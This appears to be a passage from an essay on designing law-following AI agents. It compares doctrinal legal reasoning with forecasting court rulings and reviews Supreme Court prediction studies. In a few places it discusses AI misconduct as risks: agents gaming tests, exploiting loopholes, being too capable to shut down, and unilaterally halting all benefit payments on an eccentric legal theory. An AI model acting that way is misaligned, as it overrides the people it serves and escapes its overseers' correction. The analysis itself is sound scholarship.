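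Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this situation with the training of language models. A model learns patterns from past text much as a judge learns them from past cases, and the patterns often allow several responses to something new. Developers then train the model to choose among those responses according to its values, for instance with Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles. Caputo pairs this method with Dworkin's theory. If the comparison holds, a developer who chooses those principles also influences how the agent will resolve hard legal questions. Caputo also discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks judges often reason by comparing cases and can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory behind it. An agent that worked this way would need less moral philosophy, though it would still have to decide which similarities matter.

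In *Law Without Mind*, Davis (2018) separates prediction from doctrine by the role moral judgment plays in each. He imagines a program, named Hercules after Dworkin's ideal judge, that forecasts legal outcomes better than any lawyer. Davis thinks that describing the law, or predicting how others will interpret it, requires no moral judgment. Someone who looks to the law for moral guidance does need it, because the legal sources alone are too indeterminate to tell them what to do. He concludes that Hercules could not replace lawyers unless it could also make moral judgments well. If designers want an agent to obey the law because people ought to obey it, the agent seems to need the kind of interpretation that Davis reserves for humans. That conclusion depends on his view that the sources are too indeterminate, which is more plausible for *McLoughlin* than for a thirty-day deadline.

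### Working through the benefits example

Hart gives little practical advice on how to decide a case. In *Hart and the Concepts of Law* (2006), Dworkin reports that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer considers it a serious mistake to read *The Concept of Law* as a theory of how judges should decide cases, and thinks Dworkin himself did much to spread this mistake. Caputo offers a more practical, though simplified, picture of judging, in which the judge identifies the legal issue, starts from the rules in statutes or constitutions, looks for the pattern in the precedents, extends it to the new facts and gives reasons.

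To see how an agent could do this in the benefits example, suppose the statute allows the agency to stop a payment when a claimant fails "without good reason" to report a change in income within ten days. The claimant started a part-time job, went into hospital with pneumonia the next day, stayed for two weeks, and reported the job three days after coming home. The agency wants to stop her payment because she had her phone with her in hospital.

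The agent begins with the issue and the text. The claimant missed the deadline, so the issue is whether she had a good reason. In ordinary English, serious illness is a good reason for being late with paperwork. If another section excuses a late appeal only when it was "impossible" to file on time, a textualist would find it persuasive that the legislature evidently knew how to write a stricter test and didn't use it here. A purposivist would add that the reporting rule exists to catch people who hide their earnings, and this claimant disclosed hers as soon as she was home and well enough.

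The relevant precedent is an appellate ruling in favor of a man who reported a change late after a heart operation. The agency had argued that he could have asked his daughter to phone. The court rejected this and held that a claimant has a good reason for reporting late if the illness would lead a sensible person to delay. That holding binds the court that would hear the new case.

The agency's lawyer would try to distinguish the precedent by finding a legally relevant difference between the two cases. The cases differ in many ways, and Hart observes that nobody can list in advance all the differences that might count. The man had surgery and would have needed his daughter's help to call, whereas the woman had pneumonia and her own phone. But the court's test concerns how ill the claimant was, and the court excused the man even though he could easily have arranged a call. Having a phone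 made calling a little easier for the woman, but it did not make her any less ill. The agent concludes that the precedent applies and that the agency may not stop the payment.

It can then give the official its reasons. The statute protects claimants who have a good reason for reporting late. Under the precedent, serious illness is a good reason even when a phone call was possible, and two weeks in hospital with pneumonia is serious illness. The agent can also say what evidence would change its conclusion, such as proof that the claimant had spent those two weeks working from her bed. An official who disagrees can point to the step that seems wrong, and the claimant could use the same reasons in an appeal. The argument doesn't rely on the judges' sympathies, which account for the 65%.

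This transparency protects the claimant only if someone competent examines the written reasons. The agent had to decide that the severity of the illness mattered more than the phone, and a skilled lawyer, or a language model with different instructions, could write a fluent memo reaching the opposite conclusion.

### Hart's view applied to AI agents

O'Keefe and colleagues compare their AI henchman to Holmes's bad man and offer the internal point of view as a better model. They add in a note that, on Luban's reading of Holmes, the henchman is closer to a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs attempts to collect the money. They leave open whether an AI system can truly accept a rule. Their proposal depends on developers being able to design an agent that behaves like someone who thinks the law imposes obligations. They argue that nobody has to deploy a bad AI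 agent, even though societies have to live with some bad people.

Kolt turns to Hart because of the problems with punishing AI agents. A state could deregister a law-breaking agent, confiscate its assets or shut it down. But developers may not want to build agents that give up profit to avoid these penalties, people may be unable to shut down an agent far more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat of punishment would deter it. An agent with Hart's internal point of view would obey without such threats. Kolt also hopes it would respect the spirit of the law. He cites a scenario from security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI all the world's laws and financial data and tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, including some that no human would ever notice.

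Kolt doubts that anyone yet knows how to build an agent that treats itself as bound by the law. Engineers would have to distinguish such an agent from one that merely behaves well during tests, and AI agents often find ways to score well on tests without doing what the tests were meant to measure.

Both arguments are stronger against penalty-minimising agents than against ruling-predicting agents, which obey even when nobody is likely to sue. Someone can have the internal point of view, which is an attitude towards the law, and still ask a forecaster what an unclear law requires. Schneier's scenario distinguishes prediction from doctrinal reasoning more clearly, since a court might well uphold a loophole that defeats a statute's purpose, and an agent that predicted this would use it. But a doctrinal agent would refuse only if its method of interpretation gave weight to purpose, so a strict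 textualist agent might use the loophole too.

### Unorthodox conclusions and missing answers

The main objection to a doctrinal agent is that it may reason its way to a very strange conclusion, as the Americans who deny owing income tax do. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI might draw "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" from the legal materials and act on them, which could threaten the stability of the legal order. Suppose the agent at the benefits agency studies the constitution and decides that the legislature never had the power to create the agency. On this theory every payment is unlawful, so the agent stops them all, whereas a law professor with the same theory would publish it without interrupting the payments.

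The number of agents makes this worse. Kolt warns that agents that produce legal texts will probably run on a handful of models and so share their biases and quirks. The same would hold for agents that only interpret the law. If one model's legal reasoning supports the constitutional argument, every agency that uses it may stop paying in the same week. Forecasting agents that share a model would also share its errors, but those errors should stay closer to what courts do.

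The best reply is that an agent that behaved this way would be bad at doctrinal reasoning. Doctrine includes rules about whose reading prevails. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's remark that a system of precedent "constrains judges in some cases to follow decisions they do not agree with". If higher courts have repeatedly upheld the agency's powers, a competent doctrinal agent keeps paying, whatever it thinks the constitution's text means. Hart's account of the scorer supports this reply. The standards for judging a case exist because judges accept them, so an interpretation that hardly any judge would recognise as legal reasoning is unlikely to be the law.

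This answers the objection where precedents are plentiful. The answer is weaker where courts have said little, and weaker still if the agent can persuade itself that every inconvenient precedent is distinguishable. As a safeguard, a developer could have the agent stop and consult a human lawyer whenever its conclusion departs sharply from settled legal opinion. A forecast would help detect such cases, because an agent that believes its reading would lose in any court has good reason to suspect a mistake in its argument. The claimant's 35% chance in the benefits example is not a warning of this kind, because an appellate court has already adopted the reading the agent relies on.

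A doctrinal agent may also find no answer. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish cases in which the law is hard to discern from cases in which it is indeterminate. Dworkin would tell the agent to keep looking, which would require it to rely on its moral judgment. Hart would say that a court may settle the matter by making new law, which an AI agent cannot do. The agent could refer the question to an official, or it could follow Hart's suggestion for the uncertain edge of a rule and make a guarded prediction of what the courts will do. Judges in such cases choose between competing interests, and their choice may depend on who they are and who has influence over them. If the agent predicts that choice, its designer would have to decide which of these factors it may consider.

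## Prediction limited to legally proper considerations

A forecast can be accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with the law. An agent that knows its user has bribed the judge can confidently predict a win, but the bribe doesn't make the user's conduct legal. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this problem in their research agenda, where the fourth question is how an agent should decide whether an act would probably break the law. They find prediction intuitively appealing, but they would not let the agent count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to grant a pardon.

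Constrained prediction means forecasting a court's ruling from legally proper considerations only. It is one form of the judgment prediction that O'Keefe and colleagues call crucial. The research agenda's examples of improper considerations, such as bribery, are all things an agent or its user might do to influence a case. They omit judges' own politics and habits, which are harder to classify as proper or improper and probably affect far more cases than bribery does.

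### Erie guesses

O'Keefe and colleagues compare constrained prediction to a practice of American federal courts. These courts often hear disputes between people from different states that depend on state law, such as contract or accident law. In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges must apply state law in these cases, including the decisions of the state's highest court. If those decisions don't settle the question, the federal judge predicts how that court would rule, which lawyers call an "Erie guess". This practice is meant to keep the result from depending on whether the plaintiff sues in state or federal court.

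A federal judge may even predict that the state court would abandon one of its own precedents. *Predicated Predictions* (Clerkin, 2021) traces this practice to a 1956 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court relied on a Vermont decision from 1910. The justices noted that no later Vermont ruling or pending legislation cast doubt on the decision. This would not have mattered if federal courts always had to follow a state's precedents. Federal judges now consider whether later state rulings conflict with the precedent, whether the legislature has changed a related statute, whether other states have abandoned the same rule, and what legal scholars think of it. A lawyer could openly argue any of these points in court.

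In Catholic University's *Erie and the Nature of Law*, the transcript of a 2025 event, the Harvard law professor Stephen Sachs describes what federal judges leave out when they predict how a state court would rule. If the swing justice on a state's highest court takes bribes, a federal judge may not predict a win for the richer party. A federal judge in Al Capone's Chicago could not have considered which side Capone favoured, even though local judges who feared for their families would have cared. Federal judges also apply the statutes now in force without guessing whether the legislature will soon change them.

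Sachs gives these examples to criticise Erie guesses. He thinks they show that federal courts don't really predict what state courts will do, because real prediction would conflict with everything lawyers believe about law. He also argues that guessing which new rule state judges will make is no better than guessing which statute a legislature will pass. He would prefer judges to look for existing law, as an etiquette columnist applies manners she didn't invent. O'Keefe and colleagues cite his example of the bribed justice to show how an agent could limit its predictions, but Sachs doubts that a limited prediction is a prediction at all.

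Clerkin collected 97 cases in which a federal court predicted that a state's highest court would depart from its own precedent. When he wrote, the state courts had agreed with 46 of these predictions, rejected 21, and not yet ruled on the other 30. The federal judges were right in 69% of the cases with an answer. Clerkin prefers 47%, which counts the 30 open cases as failures because state and federal courts may still be applying different rules. The higher figure is a better measure of accuracy, but it is low given that judges presumably made these predictions only when a change seemed especially likely. An agent that predicts a court will abandon a precedent should therefore expect to be wrong fairly often.

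Some legal grounds for prediction may be better than others. State courts confirmed 57% of predictions that relied on how old the precedent was and 55% of those that relied on later rulings by the state's highest court, but only 45% of those that relied on policy arguments. These figures also count open cases as failures, and the samples are too small for the differences to mean much. Judges who gave more arguments were no more likely to be right.

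A wrong prediction can do permanent harm. In 1987 a federal appeals court predicted that New York would require the owner of a stolen painting to have searched for it diligently, and the owner lost her claim. New York's highest court later rejected that requirement, but the federal court refused to reopen her case. A claimant who loses a benefit because of an agent's wrong prediction could go to court, but in the benefits example only 2% of claimants do.

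### Lower courts that anticipate their superiors

Judges usually have less freedom to predict when the higher court belongs to their own court system. The US Supreme Court tells lower courts to follow any of its precedents that directly apply, even if later decisions have undermined their reasoning, and only the Supreme Court may overrule its own decisions. Curtis (2023) found in *State Court Structure and Precedent* that courts in 48 states have similarly ordered lower courts to follow higher ones. Kansas is an exception because its rule can allow the intermediate appellate court to act on a prediction that the state supreme court would overrule a precedent.

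This difference makes some sense, because the losing party in a lower court can appeal and ask the higher court to overrule its precedent, whereas a federal judge's reading of state law normally doesn't reach the state's highest court. An AI agent at a benefits agency is more like the lower court, because an official or a claimant can take its decision to judges who can change the law. This suggests that the agent should follow a precedent that directly applies, even if it expects the highest court to overrule it.

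Scholars disagree about how far lower courts should try to predict higher courts' rulings. Evan Caminker's *Precedent and Prediction* (1994) is more favourable to the practice than Michael Dorf's *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995). Prediction can spare the parties an appeal whose result everyone expects, which matters most to a party who can't afford one. According to Clerkin's summary, Dorf is mainly concerned about judges who base their predictions on the past decisions of particular justices. He thinks this undermines the rule of law, because people may come to see the law as just the personal preferences of whoever is on the bench.

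### Confidence standards in tax law

Under American tax law, taxpayers and their advisers also make a limited prediction. A taxpayer who understates their income tax by a large amount can owe a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. The current federal regulation, eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, generally exempts a position for which the taxpayer had "substantial authority", which means that the legal authorities supporting the position must carry substantial weight compared with those against it.

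Substantial authority is a weaker standard than "more likely than not", which requires a better than 50% chance that the position would be upheld. It is stronger than a "reasonable basis". Under an earlier regulation, *Title 26 CFR 1.6661-3*, a position could have a reasonable basis if it was arguable but fairly unlikely to win in court. Under the current regulation, the chance of escaping an audit is "not relevant" to whether a position has substantial authority or a reasonable basis.

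For some transactions that taxpayers must report to the tax authority, *Section 6664*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, generally lets a taxpayer avoid the penalty only if they disclosed the relevant facts, had substantial authority for their position, and reasonably believed that it was more likely than not correct. That belief must concern only the chances of success "on the merits", given the facts and the law when the taxpayer filed the return. The taxpayer may not take into account the chance that nobody will audit the return or that the tax authority will settle. Congress evidently thought that people could estimate their chances in court while ignoring how likely the case was to get there. An agent that predicts rulings would ignore that likelihood too, while an agent that minimises penalties would take it into account.

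The two tests exclude different things. The regulation's list of authorities includes statutes, court decisions and congressional committee reports, but not textbooks or the opinions of tax professionals. A judge's known sympathies aren't on the list, so they can't help a taxpayer show substantial authority. It is less clear whether those sympathies could affect an estimate of success on the merits.

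A designer could require an AI agent to pass both tests. In the benefits example, the 65% forecast would satisfy "more likely than not" if the judges' sympathies counted. But the appellate precedent and the best reading of the statute are both against stopping the payment, so the agency would struggle to show substantial authority for doing so, and the agent would keep paying.

The tax standards are less useful for deciding what the law requires. They determine who pays a penalty, and a taxpayer who had substantial authority but turns out to be wrong still owes the tax. Under the regulation, opposing positions can also both have substantial authority. The standards are a better model for deciding how much legal risk an agent may take once it has an estimate.

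### Which facts about judges may count

Bribes are easy to exclude, but whether an agent may consider a judge's politics is harder to decide. One possible test is whether a judge could openly give the factor as a reason for the ruling. When predicting whether an agency will win a benefits case, the agent could then consider that the judge reads statutes strictly, a method many judges defend in public, but not that she dislikes people who claim benefits.

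A forecasting model may not separate legally proper considerations from improper ones. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a model that learns the "personalities, preferences, and jurisprudential commitments" of the sitting US Supreme Court justices, all of which may help it forecast their votes. A predictor limited to the proper ones would have to keep the commitments and discard the personalities, but a voting record doesn't show which of them produced each vote. For example, a judge who usually rules against claimants may read statutes strictly, dislike claimants, or both.

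Even a prediction based on judges' published reasoning can be controversial. In 1976 a federal trial court in Iowa declined to apply a state statute because justices who by then formed a majority of the state's highest court had written that it was unconstitutional or unwise. A federal appeals court disagreed and applied the statute. Four years later, the state's highest court struck it down. The trial judge relied on the justices' written legal arguments, so the prediction meets the test of openly stated reasons. Dorf's concern still applies, because the prediction depended on which justices held the seats. Clerkin found only two predictions of this kind, and state courts confirmed only one, which is too little data to tell whether the method works.

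A change in a court's membership is harder to justify as a legal reason. The Volokh Conspiracy's *(When) Should Lower Courts Try to Predict Supreme Court Rulings?*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives the example of Samuel Alito replacing Sandra Day O'Connor on the US Supreme Court. The day he took her seat, an observer could have listed the 5–4 decisions most likely to be overruled. The post gives less support to lower courts reacting to such a change than to their following the general direction of the Supreme Court's rulings. An agent has good reason to make the same distinction, because a series of rulings contains legal reasons and a new justice has not yet decided anything. If appointments counted, an act could become lawful on the day a judge retired, with no new statute or ruling. The drawback of waiting is that the agent will keep following some rules that everyone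 expects the new court to abandon.

Another approach is to predict the court as a whole. In *Statistical Precedent* (2020), Copus proposes using a machine-generated map of a court's past decisions to help appeals courts decide which cases need their attention. An agent could use a similar map to forecast how the court usually rules, whichever judges hear the case. This would reduce the influence of one unusual judge, but it would not help in the benefits example if most of the judges share the same sympathies. It would also avoid profiling individual judges, which may be illegal. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) notes that France has outlawed algorithmic tools that predict or evaluate judges' behaviour, so an agent there would need to check whether it could lawfully make such forecasts at all.

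The most difficult case is a settled habit of ruling against precedent. Suppose local judges have sided with the benefits agency in 40 of the last 60 cases like the claimant's, despite the appellate ruling. If they explained that the ruling protects only people who were too ill to use a phone, the agent has a legal interpretation to consider, and a stronger one if the appellate court lets it stand. If they issued one-line orders without mentioning the ruling, the pattern looks more like disobedience. On Hart's account, disobedience can change the law once it is widely accepted, but no particular number of cases marks that point, so the designer would have to decide how much acceptance is enough. Clerkin's figures give a weak reason for caution, since state courts confirmed only 44% of the predictions that relied on lower-court rulings against the precedent.

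### Removing the judges' leaning from the benefits example

In the benefits example, the 65% forecast reflects the sympathies of the current judges. Suppose the designer tells the agent to ignore those sympathies, and the forecast that a court would uphold the agency falls to 30%. The agent now predicts that a court deciding on proper grounds would probably rule for the claimant, so it refuses to stop the payment. The forecast stays above zero because a fair-minded judge might still distinguish the precedent, for example on the ground that this claimant had her phone with her in hospital.

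The correction has to be fairly accurate. The judges' leaning adds 35 percentage points to the forecast. Removing only a third of that would leave the forecast at about 53%, and the agent would stop the payment. Removing half would leave it at about 47%, and the agent would narrowly refuse. Deleting the judges' names from the data would not be enough, because a model trained on their past rulings would still learn that claimants tend to lose.

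A developer would also find it hard to check the correction. Scoring the corrected forecasts against real rulings doesn't help, because these judges' sympathies always affect their rulings. If the 65% forecast is well calibrated, an agent that correctly expects a fair court to favour the claimant will look wrong in about 65 of every 100 such cases. Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, the developer could compare judges with different leanings to estimate how much those leanings affect rulings. The developer could also train the model on the reasons in written opinions, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that judges often deliberately omit some of the reasoning behind their decisions.

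### Does constrained prediction collapse into doctrine?

Once the designer has removed every improper influence, only the statutes, precedents and accepted methods of interpretation seem to remain, and a doctrinal agent uses the same materials. Predicting how a judge would rule if she considered only legal reasons looks much like working out which ruling those reasons support. An older tax regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations combines the two tasks, because it weighs legal authorities by "the same analysis that a court would be expected to follow". A tax adviser who applied it could call the work either forecasting or legal reasoning. Sachs's doubts about Erie guesses support the same conclusion.

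The best reply is that a constrained predictor still defers to the courts' established views when it disagrees with them. Suppose another claimant reports a change in income late because she was caring for a sick child. No appellate court has decided whether this is a "good reason". The agent thinks it is, because the reporting rule exists to catch people who hide their earnings. But several trial courts have held in careful published opinions that only the claimant's own illness counts. Those opinions don't bind other courts, but they make it 85% likely that the next court would agree, even without any bias. A constrained predictor would therefore stop the payment, while a doctrinal agent that trusted its own reading would keep paying.

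A doctrinal agent might also respect those opinions, since lawyers treat non-binding decisions as persuasive. But it would stop the payment only if it concluded that the opinions outweighed its own argument. The constrained predictor would stop the payment even if it thought the opinions were mistaken, as long as it expected other courts to follow them for proper reasons. This deference protects the legal system from an agent's eccentric theories, but here it denies the claimant a payment that the agent believes she should receive.

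The two methods also differ when the legal sources leave a question open. A doctrinal agent that follows Dworkin's approach would use its own moral judgment to choose between the possible readings. A constrained predictor would estimate which reading judges are likely to choose, based on the moral judgments they have expressed in their opinions.

Part of the objection still holds, because someone has to decide that strict reading is a proper influence and dislike of claimants is not before the agent can make a constrained prediction. That decision depends on a view about what counts as a legal reason, and no forecast can provide one. The agent will be close to a doctrinal one if its designer excludes nearly every fact about judges, and close to an ordinary ruling-predicting one if the designer excludes only bribes and threats.

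The Volokh Conspiracy post suggests another way to combine prediction with legal reasoning. It imagines a lower-court judge with two duties: to get the law right, and to avoid wasting the parties' time and money on a decision that a higher court will probably reverse. Prediction would limit the judge's own reasoning without replacing it, and she would rely on legal principles where the forecast was unclear. In the sick-child case, an agent built this way would start with its own reading of the statute, then defer to the courts because their view is clear. If the trial courts had split evenly, it would follow its own reading and keep paying.

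## Does forecasting require knowing the law? Evidence from the US Supreme Court

A program might forecast a court's rulings accurately without understanding any law, just as Hart's observer could learn to predict rebukes in church. But if accurate forecasts require legal understanding, an agent that predicts rulings will have to learn much of what an agent reasoning from doctrine knows, and the choice between the two designs will matter less.

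Researchers have often tested this on the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices mostly review lower-court decisions. The justices vote to affirm or reverse each decision, which gives forecasters a simple target. But such a forecast leaves out the holding, the part of the ruling that binds later courts.

### The 2002 contest between a model and legal experts

Four researchers tried to predict the outcome of every case the Court would hear in the term that began in October 2002, using a statistical model and a group of legal experts. They published the full results in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) and a shorter account in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004).

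The model used six facts about each case:

- which regional federal appeals court, or circuit, it came from
- its subject area
- the type of petitioner (the party asking the Court to overturn the decision), such as an employer or an injured person
- the type of respondent (the party defending the decision)
- whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

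The model learned from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It consisted of eleven classification trees, each a series of questions where every answer leads to another question or a prediction. Two of the trees predicted whether the Court would be unanimous. If those two produced no clear prediction, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote.

The National Institute of Justice's *Decision Tree for Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor* (2013) presents one of these trees as four questions:

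1. Was the lower court's decision liberal? If so, O'Connor will vote to reverse.
2. If not, did the case come from the Second, Third, D.C. or Federal Circuit? If so, she will vote to affirm.
3. If not, was the respondent the US government? If so, she will vote to reverse.
4. If the respondent was anyone else, did the case concern civil rights, the First Amendment, economic matters or federalism? If so, she will vote to reverse, and otherwise to affirm.

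Suppose a prisoner asks the Court to overturn a conservative Fifth Circuit ruling on his right to a lawyer, and the respondent is a Texas prison official. The case reaches the last question in the tree, which predicts that O'Connor will vote to affirm.

In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a case from that term, a lower court had let the University of Michigan's law school consider race in admissions. The researchers classed that decision as liberal, so the tree predicted at its first question that O'Connor would vote to reverse. She voted to affirm. The tree made the same prediction in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, about undergraduate admissions at the same university, and was right. The undergraduate programme gave minority applicants automatic points, while the law school assessed each applicant individually. That difference mattered greatly in law, but none of the six facts captured it.

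The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. They predicted only cases in their own fields and could consult anything they liked. Like the model, they had to make their predictions before oral argument, the public hearing at which the justices question the lawyers.

The model predicted 75.0% of 68 outcomes correctly, while the experts' individual predictions were right 59.1% of the time. On the votes of individual justices they were almost equal, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts. Martin and colleagues explain that the experts were worst at predicting O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. The experts' majority view was right in 65.6% of the cases where they had one, and the model's lead over that majority view could be due to chance.

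The contest wasn't a clean test of law against politics, because the experts considered both. More than two-thirds of their survey responses rated the justices' policy preferences as important to the prediction, but the experts also relied heavily on the Court's earlier opinions. The model used no precedents or statutes. Martin and colleagues call it "essentially nonlegal" and conclude that for many cases skill in legal analysis doesn't help much with prediction.

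The exception was a group of eight cases about judicial power, most of which raised narrow procedural questions. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, an employee sued in state court under a statute that allowed suits in either state or federal court. The Court had to decide whether this wording stopped the employer from moving the case to federal court. The model predicted a 5–4 reversal. All three experts predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, and it did. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that legal knowledge helps most when the question is technical and the justices have little political stake in the answer.

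### Two centuries of votes

The 2002 model worked only for one set of nine justices. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built one that could handle any period from 1816 to 2015. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many classification trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. For each term they predicted, they trained the forest only on earlier terms. They added five trees each year, or grew a new forest if the Court's membership had changed. The inputs included the parties, the legal issue, the lower court, and each justice's past rate of reversing, dissenting and voting in a liberal or conservative direction.

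The forest correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes. Katz and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that always guesses the most common result of the previous ten terms. That rule got 67.5% of outcomes and 66.2% of votes right, which is 2.7 and 5.7 percentage points less than the forest. They chose the ten-term window with hindsight, which made the rule somewhat harder to beat.

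For most of its history the Court usually affirmed, but in the 35 terms up to 2015 it reversed in 63% of cases, so the best simple guess changed from "affirm" to "reverse". The random forest did worse relative to the simple rules after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

Neither method predicts outcomes well today. Stiglitz rebuilt both for the 2024–25 term, when always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 73% of cases. The 2002 method scored 72%. The random forest scored 75%, but one of its inputs was how long the justices took to decide, which nobody knows when the argument ends. Without such information, it scored 73%, the same as always guessing "reverse".

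### Forecasts of the 2024–25 term

Stiglitz built his own forecaster by further training a language model on about a thousand Supreme Court decisions. It used information from the lower court's decision, the briefs (the parties' written arguments) and the oral argument transcript. He compared it with the crowd on FantasySCOTUS, a prediction league law professor Josh Blackman started in 2009.

| Forecaster, 2024–25 term | Outcomes right | Votes right |
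|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | about 80% |
| Always guessing "reverse" | 73% | 65% |

His sample included only 56 cases from that term. His model predicted 46 of them correctly and the simple rule 41, a lead of five cases. The model correctly predicted only 7 of the 15 affirmances. But every outcome it predicted with at least 75% confidence was correct, so an agent could act on such a model's confident forecasts and refer the other cases to a person.

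The crowd had some advantages over the model. Players could read commentary and change their predictions until shortly before the decision. The best players predict up to 85% of cases correctly, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026). The 2024–25 winner told The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that he had listened to every oral argument since 2022.

Without the transcripts, Stiglitz's model got 40 outcomes right, one fewer than the simple rule. The written legal materials alone didn't help it predict which side would win, although they helped a little with individual votes. The model did better with the transcripts because it could use how often each justice spoke and how hostile the questions to each side were. A justice who questions one side sharply has probably begun to favour the other, but the questions alone don't show whether the reasons are legal or political.

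### Recalling a ruling instead of forecasting it

A language model can't forecast a ruling if its training data already contains the outcome. That data may include the ruling itself, news reports about it and years of commentary. If a researcher describes an old case and asks who will win, the model may recall the answer instead of predicting it. A high score would then be no evidence of how well the model will predict pending cases.

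*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect could be. The researchers gave ten recent language models the facts and the central yes-or-no question from 110 Supreme Court cases that were decided by June 2025 and had a dissent. The models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5 did so 97% of the time. Stiglitz's model scored well below that, at 82%, on a term that included many unanimous cases. The study wasn't a test of forecasting, and the researchers don't present it as one. The winning arguments may have been more persuasive to the models, but the models' training data probably also covered many of the rulings.

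Zheng and colleagues compared these answers with those the models gave when shown a profile of an unnamed judge's legal philosophy, compiled from the judge's past opinions, and asked how that judge would answer. Without a profile, the models could be right only half the time, because every case had one judge on each side and the models gave the same answer for both. With a profile, their accuracy rose to 62%, and they correctly placed 41% of the dissenting judges, up from 9%. So a judge's legal philosophy seems to help predict votes. But the models still put most dissenters on the winning side, as one would expect if they had memorized who won.

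The usual safeguard is to test a model on rulings that came after its training data. Stiglitz trained his model on terms up to 2023–24 and tested it on the next one. He built it on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, before that term began. He also avoided splitting cases at random between training and testing, as is common, because a model can then learn about the Court's mood in a term from other cases in that term. Hints of the outcomes could still have leaked in through the other language models he used to extract information from the briefs and lower-court decisions, if any of them had been trained on the rulings.

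Stiglitz also cites a 2026 paper by Amit Haim and colleagues, who gave existing language models written instructions without training them further. These models correctly predicted 76 to 82% of outcomes in the 2023–24 term, slightly fewer than the human crowd. The Court had finished that term by the summer of 2024, so the scores count as forecasts only for models whose training data ended before the rulings.

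### Forecasts of the 2025–26 term

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025–26 term. All four models came out before the term opened, so they couldn't have learned the results in training. Stillwell and Harrington found that much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment, and less from analysis of the particular case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

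The Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes an earlier informal test that found a similar error. A popular language model received the briefs from each case of the 2024–25 term and predicted that 21% of the decisions would be unanimous, but 42% were.

Some forecasts of individual cases did better. Before the Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States*, The National Law Review published predictions from three commercial legal AI tools. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which lets police collect location data from phones that were in a certain area. All three tools predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Okello Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. News reports after the oral argument had suggested that the justices favoured the police. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case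 Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the Court held 6–3 that obtaining the phone records was a search, as Chatrie had argued. The tools picked the more successful side but not the vote. Always guessing "reverse" would have given the same prediction, so this success isn't strong evidence of legal skill.

The Economist ran a forecaster called SCOTUSbot on prominent cases. The magazine's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* reported that SCOTUSbot predicted Trump would lose 8–1 in his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. He lost, with justices from both ideological camps against him. That result would have been hard to predict from the conservative majority's usual sympathies alone.

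People also forecast the Court's rulings on prediction markets, where they buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Traders staked about $10 million on whether the justices would uphold Trump's worldwide tariffs. The chance of a government win, as implied by contract prices, barely moved when the parties filed their briefs but fell from about 40% to 25% on the day of the oral argument. The government lost in February 2026. The briefs may have had little effect because traders already knew the main legal arguments.

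All of these forecasts came from systems less capable than current ones. A newer model might forecast better and might rely more on legal analysis.

### Does legal argument improve a forecast?

A legal realist can find a lot of support in these results. In 2002, a model using six simple facts about each case predicted outcomes better than a group of distinguished lawyers. In 2024–25, a language model given information from the briefs picked no more winners than a rule anyone can apply without reading them. Stiglitz's full model did best on decisions issued in June, predicting 90% correctly. Those are often the term's most important cases, and he thinks the model did well because many of them divided the justices along familiar ideological lines. If legal reasons drove the Court's decisions, a forecaster who studied those reasons should have a clear advantage, but that advantage is hard to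 find in the most prominent cases.

A defender of doctrine can answer that a forecaster may succeed without knowing the judges' reasons. The justices often take a case because they suspect that the lower court made a legal mistake, so guessing "reverse" works because of their legal judgment, even if the guesser has used none. Predicting the outcome also leaves out most of the legal work. Two forecasters may both predict a reversal when only one knows whether the ruling will affect a single employer or every employer in the country.

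Some of the models' mistakes suggest that law matters too. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man had been convicted of making false statements to a federal agency, and the Court had to decide whether the statute also covered misleading statements that were literally true. Stiglitz's model predicted that Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, but both voted against it. Stiglitz suggests that their textualism outweighed their usual lack of sympathy for criminal defendants. The model got only 67% of Alito's votes and 70% of Thomas's right, compared with 86% for the liberal justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. If ideology explained everything, the votes of the most conservative justices should be easy to predict too. With about 56 votes for each justice, though, chance could explain part of these differences.

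### Why Supreme Court cases are unusual

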